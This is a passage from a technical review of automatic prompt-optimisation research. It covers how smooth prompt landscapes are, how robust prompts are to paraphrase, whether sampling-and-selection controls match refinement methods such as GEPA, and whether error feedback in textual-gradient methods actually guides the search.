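The usual measure of smoothness is the autocorrelation ρ(d), which is the correlation between the scores of two prompts a distance d apart, calculated over many pairs. In a smooth landscape it is high for close pairs and falls gradually as d grows, while in a rugged landscape it is low or erratic even for close pairs. Studies of prompts mostly use the cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

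In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) measured how smooth prompt space is for the task of spotting errors in short statements. The 100 test cases covered ten kinds of error, such as spelling, arithmetic and false facts. Each case paired a correct statement with a copy containing one error. One Llama 3.2 model looked for the errors, and a second graded its answers.

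Hintze collected prompts in two ways. The first used a fixed template, "You are a helpful assistant, check the next statement, pay attention to", followed by a list of kinds of error. Including or omitting each of ten kinds gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prompts. The second repeatedly altered existing prompts, favouring new ones that lay far from the rest, until there were 1,000. The table compares the two samples.

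| | Enumerated from a template | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Distance between prompts | 0.002 to 0.385 | 0.102 to 1.225 |
| Accuracy | Close to 0.5 | From near 0 to just over 0.6 |
| Correlation as distance grows | Falls smoothly | Starts low, peaks near 0.3, then falls |

The same task and model therefore gave a smooth landscape with one sample of prompts and a rugged one with the other. Hintze concludes that the apparent shape depends on how researchers generate the prompts. The template explains much of the smoothness, because two prompts that differ only in whether they mention spelling are similar and will often score alike. The diversified sample has no pairs closer than 0.102 and probably few close pairs, so there is less evidence for its low correlation at short distances.

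Hintze then tested whether short steps could escape from bad prompts. Each simulated walk started at one of the 50 worst prompts in a sample. Each step moved at random to another prompt within a set distance, regardless of its score, and Hintze's program recorded the best score found on each walk. A walk ended after 50 steps, after ten steps without a new best, or when no other prompt was within that distance.

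In the enumerated sample, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise the average best score from 0.458 to 0.61. In the diversified sample, the average stayed at 0.086 with short steps and rose to about 0.54 once steps could be 0.4 to 0.5 long. Hintze takes this as proof that small changes cannot escape the local optima of a rugged landscape.

However, the design would produce a similar result even in a smooth landscape. The two closest prompts in the diversified sample are 0.102 apart, so a walk limited to shorter steps can't move, and one with a slightly higher limit may find few prompts within reach. With a very high limit, every prompt is within reach, so the walk amounts to random draws, and the best of a dozen will usually be much better than one of the worst prompts. The jump at 0.4 to 0.5 may therefore reflect how widely the sample was spaced. These walks couldn't write a new prompt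 between two existing ones, as a real search can.

The best prompts in the wide sample scored just over 0.6, about the same as the best prompts from the template. So for this task and model, a thorough search of one narrow family of prompts would have done about as well as a search of the much wider space.

### Measuring smoothness with a semivariogram

Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness on three harder tasks with the semivariogram, which geologists use to estimate how quickly the amount of ore changes from one place to another. They used it to estimate how quickly accuracy changes with the distance between prompts.

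They preferred it to the autocorrelation because their prompts formed clusters with different average scores. The autocorrelation compares each score with a single overall average, and in such data it gave spurious negative values. The semivariogram uses only the differences within pairs:

γ(d) = (1/2N) Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

The sum covers the N pairs of prompts that lie about d apart, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the accuracies of the two prompts in a pair. For a single pair with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74, γ is 0.06²/2 = 0.0018. If similar prompts score alike, γ is small at short distances and grows with distance until it levels off.

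Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

to their data. The constant c₀, called the nugget, is the difference that remains between prompts with almost no distance between them, which Zhu and colleagues treat as measurement noise. The constant c₁ is the part of the variation that depends on distance. The range a determines how far the similarity extends, because under this model the correlation, with noise left out, is

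ρ(d) = e^(−d/a)

The three tasks were translating descriptions of financial formulas into code (Formula), labelling items in financial text (FiNER), and operating simulated phone and computer applications (AppWorld). DeepSeek-V3.1 was the target model. The last column shows how much the prompts' accuracies varied overall, calculated as the square root of c₀ + c₁.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at 0.1 | Correlation at 0.3 | Standard deviation (points) |
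|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5.9 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 7.2 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 4.4 |

Prompt space is much smoother for FiNER than for the other two tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a rule for telling one pair of labels apart also helps with related labels, so different prompts with similar rules do about equally well.

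For two prompts 0.1 apart, the fitted curve also implies a root-mean-square difference in accuracy of at least √(2 × 0.00346 × 0.44), or about 5.5 points, on Formula. The same calculation gives at least 2.3 points on FiNER and 6.6 on AppWorld. A rewrite that moves a Formula prompt this far could easily gain or lose five points, so the old prompt's score is only a rough guide to the new one's.

Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracies become "effectively uncorrelated", but the model's correlation at that distance is still e⁻¹, or 0.37. It doesn't fall to 0.05 until three times the range, which is about 0.5 on Formula and AppWorld and 2.0 on FiNER. Similarity therefore extends further than their description implies, which makes the landscapes easier to search. Noise makes them harder to search, because it multiplies the correlation between measured scores by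 c₁/(c₀ + c₁), the share of the variation that isn't noise. If noise made up half of the variation, for example, a correlation of 0.57 would shrink to 0.29. Zhu and colleagues list only the sum of c₀ and c₁, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The choice of prompts also matters here, as it did in Hintze's study. Zhu and colleagues measured only prompts that had entered the small pool of leading candidates in one of their searches. Each task had about 270 candidates (three strategies, three runs per strategy and about 30 candidates per run), and between 58 and 96 of them entered the sample. The search discarded rewrites that lay close to their parents but scored far worse, so those pairs are missing from the measurements. The full landscape may therefore be more rugged than the fitted curves suggest. Selection can also make the landscape look more rugged than it is, because surviving prompts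 tend to score alike, and noise then makes up more of the remaining differences.

Prompt space can also be smooth on average but have large local jumps. For example, swapping two fields in GEPA's defective seed raised accuracy by more than 60 points while barely changing the wording. One such jump hardly changes a correlation calculated over thousands of pairs, but it can matter more to a user than everything else the search finds.

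Finally, a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in every study. Hintze used a different embedding model from Zhu and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues found that switching the embedding changed how many good regions were visible on their maps. It is therefore sounder to compare Zhu and colleagues' three tasks with each other, under one embedding, than to compare their ranges with Hintze's peak at 0.3.

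### Does ruggedness predict which search works?

If smoothness determined which search strategy works best, simple local methods should win on FiNER, and methods that explore more should win on Formula and AppWorld. Zhu and colleagues tested three strategies in the same ten-round loop. In each round, the optimiser model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three candidate prompts, and the best one replaced the current prompt only if it performed better.

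- **Residual search:** the optimiser model reads the current best prompt with a summary of its errors and writes three independent rewrites. A high temperature makes them more varied.
- **Genetic algorithm:** the search keeps two prompts. The optimiser model combines them into one candidate and writes two others by altering a single parent.
- **SAGE:** several AI agents write and run code to analyse the errors. They propose eight explanations, investigate five, and write three new prompts based on the results. Zhu and colleagues also used this strategy on a live mental-health chatbot.

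The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Among the older methods, Dynamic Cheatsheet collects hints while the target model works through the test, and ACE learns lessons from training examples one at a time.

| Method | Formula | AppWorld | FiNER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 67.5 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Worked examples | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.5 | – | 72.3 |
| GEPA | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.5 |
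| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 69.5 | 65.5 | 74.1 |
| ACE | 85.0 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Residual search | 85.5 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 85.5 | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| SAGE | 86.5 | 79.2 | 76.5 |

SAGE came first on Formula and the genetic algorithm on AppWorld, although the two were equally rugged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict the best strategy, and that the kind of error matters more. They expect careful diagnosis to help on Formula, where one mistake in reasoning leads to others, and simpler methods to be enough on AppWorld, where errors tend to be specific to individual tasks.

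The differences are too small to support either conclusion firmly. SAGE leads by one point on Formula, or two of the 200 test examples. It trails the genetic algorithm by 0.6 points on AppWorld, or one of 168 tasks, and residual search by one point on FiNER, or about four of 441 examples. Averaging three runs reduces some of the chance variation, but not the part that comes from the choice of test examples, which were the same in all three. With only three tasks, it is also easy to invent an explanation after the fact for why a method led on one task and trailed on another.

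Residual search improves a single prompt without keeping alternatives, yet it finished within two points of the best strategy on every task, including the two rugged ones. This supports the idea that improving one prompt is often enough. The method isn't purely local, though, because its instructions also let the optimiser model "take a completely different angle", so it could leave the current region in a single rewrite.

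The result seems to conflict with GEPA's selection experiment, in which drawing parents from several good prompts roughly doubled the gain. Differences between the two searches might explain this. Zhu and colleagues used a much stronger optimiser model, showed it a summary of all the errors, and scored every candidate on the full training set. GEPA used three examples at a time for feedback and for its first test of each candidate. A search may need to keep alternative prompts mainly when its proposals are weak or its scores unreliable, but nobody has tested this by changing one factor at a time.

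The large gap between GEPA and the three new strategies is also inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues guarantee the same optimiser model only for their own strategies, so some of the gap may come from a stronger optimiser model.

The FiNER results also show that a smooth landscape doesn't guarantee a good final prompt. SAGE reached the highest training accuracy there, and its prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens as it added rules for telling labels apart. The prompts from the other two strategies levelled off near 3,000 tokens and scored about as well or better on the test. The smooth landscape made it easy to keep improving on the training examples, but the later improvements didn't carry over to the test.

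### Prompts that survive a paraphrase

Small edits may make a prompt much worse even when none would improve it. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives evidence of sharp changes between similar prompts, in this case prompts that make one language model grade the output of others. Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of each grading prompt. The versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93 (a distance of 0.07), and human annotators generally agreed that they asked for the same evaluation, but the resulting grades agreed poorly.

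Two prompts can often disagree and still be equally accurate. If each leads to the right grade in 80 per cent of cases but they fail on different cases, they disagree 40 per cent of the time. Average accuracy can therefore vary more smoothly across prompts than the model's behaviour on single examples.

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, a paper at the ICLR conference, propose to search for prompts that keep their accuracy when someone rewords them. Their measure starts from the loss L(p), which for these tasks is the share of wrong answers under prompt p. They then take the worst loss among all prompts close to p in meaning:

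L_S(p, ρ) = max over p′ ∈ B(p, ρ) of L(p′)

B(p, ρ) is the set of paraphrases within a distance ρ of the prompt (ρ is not a correlation here). A language model judges whether a paraphrase is close enough, so the measure doesn't depend on embeddings. The gap between L_S and L is the prompt's textual sharpness. Suppose one prompt gets 90 per cent right but its worst paraphrase gets 70, while another gets 86 per cent right and its worst paraphrase gets 83. The first has a sharpness of 20 points and the second has a sharpness of 3. An ordinary search would choose the first prompt, and a search that minimises L_S would choose the second.

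Nobody can test every paraphrase of a prompt, so in each round of the method, TARE, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program finds the one that performs worst on three training examples. The optimiser model reads the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, their losses and a criticism of the failures, then writes a new prompt. The program generates three paraphrases each of the old and new prompts and keeps the prompt with the better worst case. The improvement must also hold on validation examples.

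A second version, ATARE, varies different parts of the prompt by different amounts. It changes strict requirements such as the output format only slightly, changes advice on method moderately, and rewrites style freely. In a counting task, it might turn "a helpful counting assistant" into "a cheerful counter" but would keep the requirement to give only a number.

Wan and colleagues tested TARE and ATARE on object counting, scheduling, tracking swapped objects and school mathematics, with five target models. With GPT-4o as the optimiser model, a plain request to reason step by step averaged 82.7 per cent over the 20 combinations of task and model. TextGrad averaged 85.2, TARE 87.5 and ATARE 88.8. ATARE's gains over TextGrad ranged from zero to 12.2 points. The largest was for Llama 3 8B on tracking objects, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99 per cent on that task with every method. Three of the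 four tasks had only 100 test examples, so individual differences of a few points could be chance, but neither TARE nor ATARE scored below TextGrad in any combination.

These are ordinary test accuracies of the final prompts. Wan and colleagues say their prompts keep their accuracy under paraphrase, but they don't report the accuracy of paraphrased versions. The results show the method finds better prompts than TextGrad on these tasks, but they don't show whether those prompts are less sharp.

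The higher accuracy may have a simpler cause than a flatter landscape. TARE evaluates each prompt using three paraphrases on three examples, or nine rollouts, so a prompt is less likely to be kept because of one lucky wording. When Wan and colleagues used only one or two paraphrases, accuracy fell only slightly. With a single paraphrase there is no worst case to select, so much of the gain probably comes from other parts of the method, such as the criticism given to the optimiser model or the extra check on validation examples.

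## The case that sampling and selection do most of the work

All the optimisers described so far generate candidate prompts, score them and keep the best. According to the third position, these steps produce most of the gain. Researchers can test this by comparing an elaborate optimiser with one that only draws prompts independently and selects the best. If the simpler one scores as well, then refinement, which uses earlier candidates to write later ones, explains little of the improvement.

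Selection alone can produce large gains. Suppose the accuracies of the prompts an optimiser model writes for a task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, roughly the spread Zhu and colleagues measured. If the program could measure accuracy exactly, the best of 20 independent prompts would on average beat a typical one by about 9 points, and the best of 200 by about 14. As more prompts were sampled, the best score would rise quickly and then flatten, as it does in many published searches, even though independent draws can't get stuck at a local optimum.

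### Random strings and well-chosen examples

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) took sampling to an extreme by drawing random tokens from a model's vocabulary and using them as separators, the short strings between a text and its label in a classification prompt. Across nine tasks and eight models, random separators performed within 1 per cent of earlier methods that use a language model to generate the prompt. On average, a random separator had a better than 40 per cent chance of beating one chosen by a person. However, separators contain no rules or advice, so this doesn't show that good instructions are equally easy to find.

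In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared searching for a better instruction with searching for better worked examples. The examples were validation questions that the target model had already answered correctly, together with its reasoning, so they needed no extra labelling. The simplest example search drew 32 random sets of three, scored each on the validation questions and kept the best. The instruction optimisers, including APE, OPRO and ProTeGi, could also test 32 prompts each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks, with Google's PaLM 2 as the target model.

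| Instruction | No examples | Three random examples | Best of 32 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| Written by ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 |

ProTeGi was the strongest of the instruction optimisers, but its instruction alone did worse than the unoptimised instruction with the best random set of examples. With random examples added, ProTeGi's instruction did about as well. The highest score in the table required searching for both the instruction and the examples, which took twice as many tests.

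This result is mainly about which part of the prompt to search, but the same paper also allows a direct comparison of sampling and refinement. Refining sets of examples added almost nothing over drawing them at random. The refining search started with eight random sets, then repeatedly took the best set and swapped one example in it, using the same total of 32 tests as random search. With PaLM 2, it beat random search by 0.8 points, averaged over five ways of choosing the instruction. With the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, it trailed random search by 0.4 points, averaged over three ways.

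Some of the gains from instruction optimisers also came from examples. The optimiser model often copied validation questions into the instructions it wrote. One ProTeGi prompt, for a task about adjective order, scored 84.5 per cent in full, 80.5 per cent with only the copied examples and 71.0 per cent without them.

Agrawal and colleagues responded to this work when they introduced GEPA, which outscored MIPROv2 even though it rewrites only instructions and MIPROv2 also searches for examples. They attribute the result both to GEPA's design and to newer models being better at following instructions, and note that GEPA's prompts often consist of detailed rules. The advantage of examples over instructions may therefore have shrunk since 2024. It is still unclear whether GEPA's instructions are better than the best of a similar number of instructions written independently.

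### A control without refinement

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, from November 2026, Bohe Chen tests this with a control called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS). It works as follows.

1. The program picks a few training examples at random.
2. A frozen optimiser model, whose weights never change, reads them and writes a prompt.
3. The program scores the prompt on a fixed set of validation examples.
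4. It keeps the prompt if it beats the best so far, then starts again with new examples.

This is close to the non-iterative version of APE; the iterative version levelled off after about three rounds. The target model doesn't see the training examples unless the optimiser model copies them into the prompt. No candidate affects the next one, so any gain comes from the optimiser model's first attempts and from selecting among them.

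Chen first applied the control to StablePrompt, which uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to adjust the optimiser model's weights so that it writes high-scoring prompts more often. Chen froze those weights and left the rest of the method unchanged, including its running list of the best prompts. Gemma-1.1-7B, a small Google model from 2024, was both optimiser and target. The scores are averages of three runs.

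| Tasks | With PPO | Frozen | Gain from PPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text classification | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 to 2.0 |
| Harder classification | 57.6 | 57.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 1.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.9 | 54.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| Text generation | 63.0 | 60.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.4 |
| Inferring an instruction from examples | 48.7 | 44.3 | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.7 |

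Training the optimiser model made no detectable difference on classification, although the first interval allows an effect of about two points either way. Training helped on the other tasks. The 4.4-point gap in the last row disappeared when the frozen version made 100 passes through the training data instead of 30, so extra sampling could replace training there. Chen didn't run PPO for 100 passes.

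On the standard classification tasks, the frozen version cost about a third as much as PPO but took longer, at 4.8 hours compared with 4.0. It cost less because, without training, the program ran on a graphics processor that cost about 40 cents an hour instead of $1.50.

Because this audit changed only the training, it isolates the effect of PPO. It can't show what share of the total gain comes from selection, because the comparison includes no score for an unoptimised prompt. It also doesn't test reflection, which StablePrompt doesn't use.

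### An exact tie with GEPA

Chen's second audit compared DCPS with GEPA and MIPROv2 on six tasks from GEPA's own evaluation. With GPT-4.1-mini as both optimiser and target, DCPS and GEPA each averaged 61.14 per cent, and MIPROv2 averaged 56.85. DCPS used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, while GEPA used 3,936. The average cost, including the final test, was $7.70 for DCPS and $11.34 for GEPA.

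| Task | Seed | DCPS | GEPA | DCPS lead | DCPS rollouts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | −6.0 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | −4.7 | 620 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 320 | 1,839 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 1.7 | 620 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 | 920 | 2,426 |
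| HoVer (claims) | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 5.0 | 7,068 | 7,051 |

The averages are equal because GEPA's combined lead of 10.7 points on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math happens to match DCPS's combined lead on the last three tasks. The two methods therefore have different strengths, and a different choice of tasks could have put either one ahead. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 62.5 and DCPS 62.1, and each of the five tasks had the same leader as with the other model. This agreement makes the pattern less likely to be pure chance, though both models answered the same test questions.

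DCPS got about four fifths of GEPA's gain on HotpotQA by writing 20 prompts. On LiveBench-Math, it got less than half of GEPA's gain with GPT-4.1-mini, and with Qwen3-8B it gained 0.1 points while GEPA gained 5.6. Sampling and selection can therefore account for most of the improvement on one task and almost none on another.

In PUPA, a system must remove private details from a request before passing it to an outside model. DCPS may have led on this task because the prompt it found gave one general rule for removing those details. GEPA's prompt was about four times as long and included exceptions based on particular training cases, which Chen says did not carry over to the test.

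### What the tie depends on

The tie depends on Chen's decision to give DCPS more rollouts on HoVer. DCPS first scored 45.7 per cent there with 620 rollouts. Chen judged this budget too small and extended the run to GEPA's scale, which raised the score to 54.7. With the first result, DCPS would have averaged 59.6 over the six tasks. On the other five tasks, DCPS used about a fifth as many rollouts as GEPA. Larger budgets on two of those tasks raised the score on one and lowered it on the other.

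The difference in rollouts is also weaker evidence about refinement than it seems, because DCPS used fewer mainly by measuring each prompt less precisely. On HotpotQA, DCPS scored its 20 prompts on 50 validation examples each, while GEPA's rollout budget allows at most 22 full validations on 300 examples each. The two methods thus fully scored similar numbers of prompts. GEPA could save rollouts in the same way, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest smaller validation sets. GEPA's six-point lead on this task could also come partly from more accurate selection rather than better rewriting.

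Each score in the table comes from a single run. Where there were several runs, Chen reported the one with the best validation score, but the rollout count covers only one run. Results can also change considerably when someone else repeats the experiment. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.2 in the original evaluation, four points more than in Chen's. On AIME-2025 it scored 59.3 in the original and 48.0 in Chen's, partly because the seed prompt also scored nine points lower in Chen's.

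DCPS removes reflection, successive rewriting and the Pareto front all at once, so a tie with GEPA can't show which of them matters. One might help while another does harm. GEPA's own selection experiment is more informative because it changed only how parents were chosen, and that made a difference of more than six points.

### Where refinement won

Defenders of refinement can point to HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, and to a reason why sampling might fail on some tasks. Suppose a good prompt needs two particular instructions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any new prompt, independently of the other. A program that draws 20 prompts has a 64 per cent chance of finding any given one of them, but it would need 400 draws on average to find a prompt with both. A method that keeps whichever instruction it finds first and then looks for the other needs only about 30. This advantage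 exists only if each instruction raises the score by itself and the program measures scores accurately enough to detect the increase.

On this account, sampling is enough when one good rule solves most of the problem, as on PUPA, and refinement is better when improvements have to build on one another. GEPA also has an advantage in systems with several steps, because its optimiser model is shown what happened at each step, while DCPS's is shown only training examples, which don't reveal where the system went wrong. Chen considers this a plausible reason for GEPA's lead on HotpotQA but hasn't tested it separately. HoVer also requires several document searches, yet DCPS beat GEPA there on an equal budget, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

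Another possibility is that refinement matters but elaborate search doesn't. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) have a strong model repeatedly revise a single prompt after reading the results of its rollouts, without keeping a population or a Pareto front. Their method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger optimiser models. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for short searches with GPT-4.1-mini. A simple method that rewrites a parent prompt solved its search examples at least as often as GEPA on four of five main tasks, over ten runs each and with the same cap on calls. These results are evidence against the need for wide exploration, but they don't support the third position, because both methods build each new prompt from an earlier one.

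### Looking for a matched test

A fair test would give every method the same optimiser model, target model and examples, and would count the optimiser model's calls as well as the rollouts. It would start with independent draws and add one ingredient at a time, first rewriting the best prompt without feedback, then adding feedback, and finally using several parents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s points, each method needs roughly 16(s/d)² runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the 5 per cent significance level. With s = 3 and d = 2, that is 36 runs per method.

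The closest experiments each meet only some of these conditions. Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025), in *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering*, ran each method 20 times on each of 13 tasks, with GPT-3.5 and a budget of 30 full evaluations. TRIPLE, which selects from a fixed pool of prompts, averaged 56.1 per cent, and EvoPrompt, which evolves new ones, averaged 59.0. Runs on a single task typically varied by about nine points, but each average covers 260 runs, so the three-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

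EvoPrompt's lead over TRIPLE is weak evidence for refinement, because it was just as large after only ten evaluations, at 56.3 against 53.3 per cent. EvoPrompt's population holds ten prompts, so if scoring the first population counts towards the budget, it was ahead before it had produced any new prompts from that population. From ten to 30 evaluations, both methods gained about 2.8 points. EvoPrompt probably started with better prompts, and evolving them raised its score no faster than TRIPLE improved its choice from the pool.

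Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan's own method scored 62.8 per cent, higher than both. It builds prompts from features such as tone, role and choice of examples, and uses the scores so far to estimate which features help. It then tests the combination that should be most informative. The method differs from both blind sampling and rewriting a good prompt, and its success suggests that past scores can guide a search even without written feedback.

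*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on seven tasks and five current open models, with three runs each and a cap of 250 rollouts. The paper's own method, BudgetAPO, which refines one prompt using failed answers, averaged 63.5 per cent, compared with 61.5 for OPRO, 59.9 for GEPA and 59.0 for the seed prompt. The cap put GEPA at a disadvantage because its first validation pass alone can take 300 rollouts, and it returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86 per cent of runs. A fair comparison therefore needs several budgets.

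One variant of BudgetAPO comes close to being a generate-and-select control, though none of the six methods was one. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the failed answers and asked the optimiser model only to raise the current prompt's score. With Gemma-4-31B as the target, BudgetAPO's average gain over the seed fell from 6.0 points to 4.4, so nearly three quarters of it remained without any feedback on errors. The largest loss was 5.5 points on HotpotQA, where GEPA also had its biggest lead over DCPS. But each new prompt still built on the best one so far, so some of the remaining gain may come from refinement.

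In a study with more repeated runs, the best method depended heavily on the task. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, ran APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA nine times each on two tasks, with Gemma 3 12B as the target model. They judged each final prompt by its accuracy on the groups of examples where it did worst. APE beat the seed prompt in all nine runs on detecting contradictions between sentences, but in none on detecting toxic comments. GEPA beat it in three runs on contradictions and one on toxic comments. On a third task, detecting toxic comments in six languages, GEPA had the largest average gain over three runs. The methods had different budgets, so these results don't show whether sampling or refinement works better.

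Adding DCPS to the BudgetAPO experiment would supply the missing comparison and take little extra compute. BudgetAPO scores each candidate on roughly 10 to 25 examples, so 250 rollouts would be enough to score 10 to 25 independent prompts.

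## Whether feedback on errors guides the search

BudgetAPO kept most of its gain without feedback on errors, yet many methods rely on reflection, in which the optimiser model explains why answers failed. If these explanations point towards better prompts, refinement can get something from each rollout that independent sampling cannot. Otherwise, reflection only uses extra computation to produce varied prompts, and the improvement comes from selecting among them. One way to test this is to falsify the feedback and see whether the final prompts get worse.

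### The textual-gradient analogy

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended ProTeGi's analogy between criticisms and gradients to systems that call several models in turn. A criticism of the final output leads to a criticism of the step before it, and so on back to the prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned the analogy into a testable hypothesis.

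Here θ is the prompt, x is a question, y is its correct answer and ŷ = f(x; θ) is the target model's answer. The evaluation L is a text that shows the question, the target model's answer and the correct answer side by side. In each round, the method sends three requests to the optimiser model.

1. How should the answer change to get a better evaluation? The reply plays the part of ∂L/∂ŷ.
2. How should the prompt change so that the answer improves in this way? The reply plays the part of ∂L/∂θ.
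3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly. This stands for the step θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ, where α is the step size.

The second request corresponds to the chain rule of calculus:

∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) · (∂L/∂ŷ)

In ordinary training, L is a number that measures error. If raising a parameter by one unit raises the output by 3, and each unit of output raises the error by 2, the error rises by 6, so the parameter should go down. A small enough step is certain to reduce the error. In the text version, the target model might answer "unknown" to a logic puzzle. The first reply might call for a definite answer, the second might suggest an instruction to test both possibilities, and the third would add that instruction to the prompt. Each reply sounds reasonable, but no arithmetic links them, and α has no defined value.

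Defenders of the method make a weaker claim. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves call the gradient a metaphor, and *Feedback Descent* (2025) describes feedback as a "heuristic directional cue" that is approximate and occasionally contradictory. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues found in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (2024) that language models optimise especially well when the feedback indicates which way to move. That finding doesn't show how well a model can work out the direction from failed answers. Even the weaker claim implies that the content of the feedback matters, and that criticism based on a false answer should often send the search the wrong way.

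The original evaluation of ProTeGi gave the analogy some support. Pryzant and colleagues compared it with a search that only paraphrases. Both generated the same number of new candidates per prompt, and ProTeGi scored 3.9 per cent higher on average. But the paraphrases had to keep the meaning of the old prompt, while ProTeGi's edits could change it, so the gap may come from that freedom and not from the criticism. Pryzant and colleagues also noticed edits that did not properly use the criticism. In one, the criticism was that the prompt overlooked sarcastic and indirect language, but the edited prompt gave a general definition of hate speech, which the optimiser model could have written without seeing the error.

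### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, as both the target and the optimiser model. The three tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and sums with made-up operators (Multistep Arithmetic). Each search went once through 30 training questions in batches of three.

For each setting, they ran 30 searches without validation, in which every new prompt replaced the old one whatever its quality. They ran only five with validation because these used so many tokens. In the validated searches, the optimiser model wrote three prompts per batch, and the program kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. All the experiments together cost about $42,500.

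In the main test, the evaluation listed a wrong answer as correct for every question. For the science questions this was the next option in the list, for the puzzles a random answer, and for the sums the true result plus a random number between −10 and 10. In 12 comparisons with correct labels, Melcer and colleagues found that training on the wrong labels caused no significant fall in test accuracy, although it should have ruined the prompts if feedback worked like a gradient.

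The strength of this evidence depends on how large a fall in accuracy the comparisons could detect. An unvalidated comparison, with 30 runs, had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.8 times the standard deviation of accuracy between runs, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a fall half that size. A validated comparison, with five runs, had a 12 per cent chance of detecting even the larger fall, so the validated results are almost no evidence either way. In the unvalidated runs that used all three requests, correct labels did slightly better than wrong ones on each task, by amounts that chance could easily produce. These results make the large effect predicted by the literal hypothesis unlikely, but correct labels may still help a little.

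Removing the labels altogether significantly reduced accuracy on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs. It made no significant difference on the other two tasks. A possible reason why no label was worse than a false one is that the target model answered "unknown" too often on the Web of Lies puzzles. A random label almost always marks such an answer as wrong, which it usually is, whereas without a label the optimiser model may not detect the error.

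Melcer and colleagues also tested the supposed chain rule by replacing its three requests with a single one that asked directly for a new prompt. The three requests had no consistent advantage. They did better on Web of Lies without validation, but the single request may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic, and the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

They also checked for overfitting, which gradient training on 30 questions would normally cause. After ten passes through the training questions, accuracy on them was about the same as after the first. When the labels were wrong, the target model didn't learn to reproduce them.

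Seeing the questions and answers still helped, even though the correctness of the labels made little difference. Asking the model to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning gave no significant improvement over the seed on any task. Asking it to improve the prompt, without showing it examples, helped on the science questions and the sums. Feedback did better than that request on the sums and, when there was no validation, on the puzzles.

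Melcer and colleagues suggest that the prompts mostly contain the general format of the task and broad advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to fit a length limit, and rarely an insight from a particular question. Other studies have found gains of this kind. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent with a prompt that told it to give only the boxed answer. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) instead found that more outputs included reasoning after optimisation. The seed prompt for HotpotQA demanded a JSON object and nothing else, and 3 per cent of outputs put reasoning before the object. That share rose to 39 per cent with GEPA's prompts and 62 per cent with MIPROv2's, and accuracy rose too, although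 the prompts still demanded only JSON.

Wrong labels do more harm when they reach the target model directly, as they should if this reading is right. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a test of worked examples placed in the prompt. Mislabelling 30 per cent of the pool of examples at random lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and plausible wrong labels lowered it by 7.0. An optimiser model that turns its examples into general advice leaves out most of the false details.

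### A false rule that raised the score

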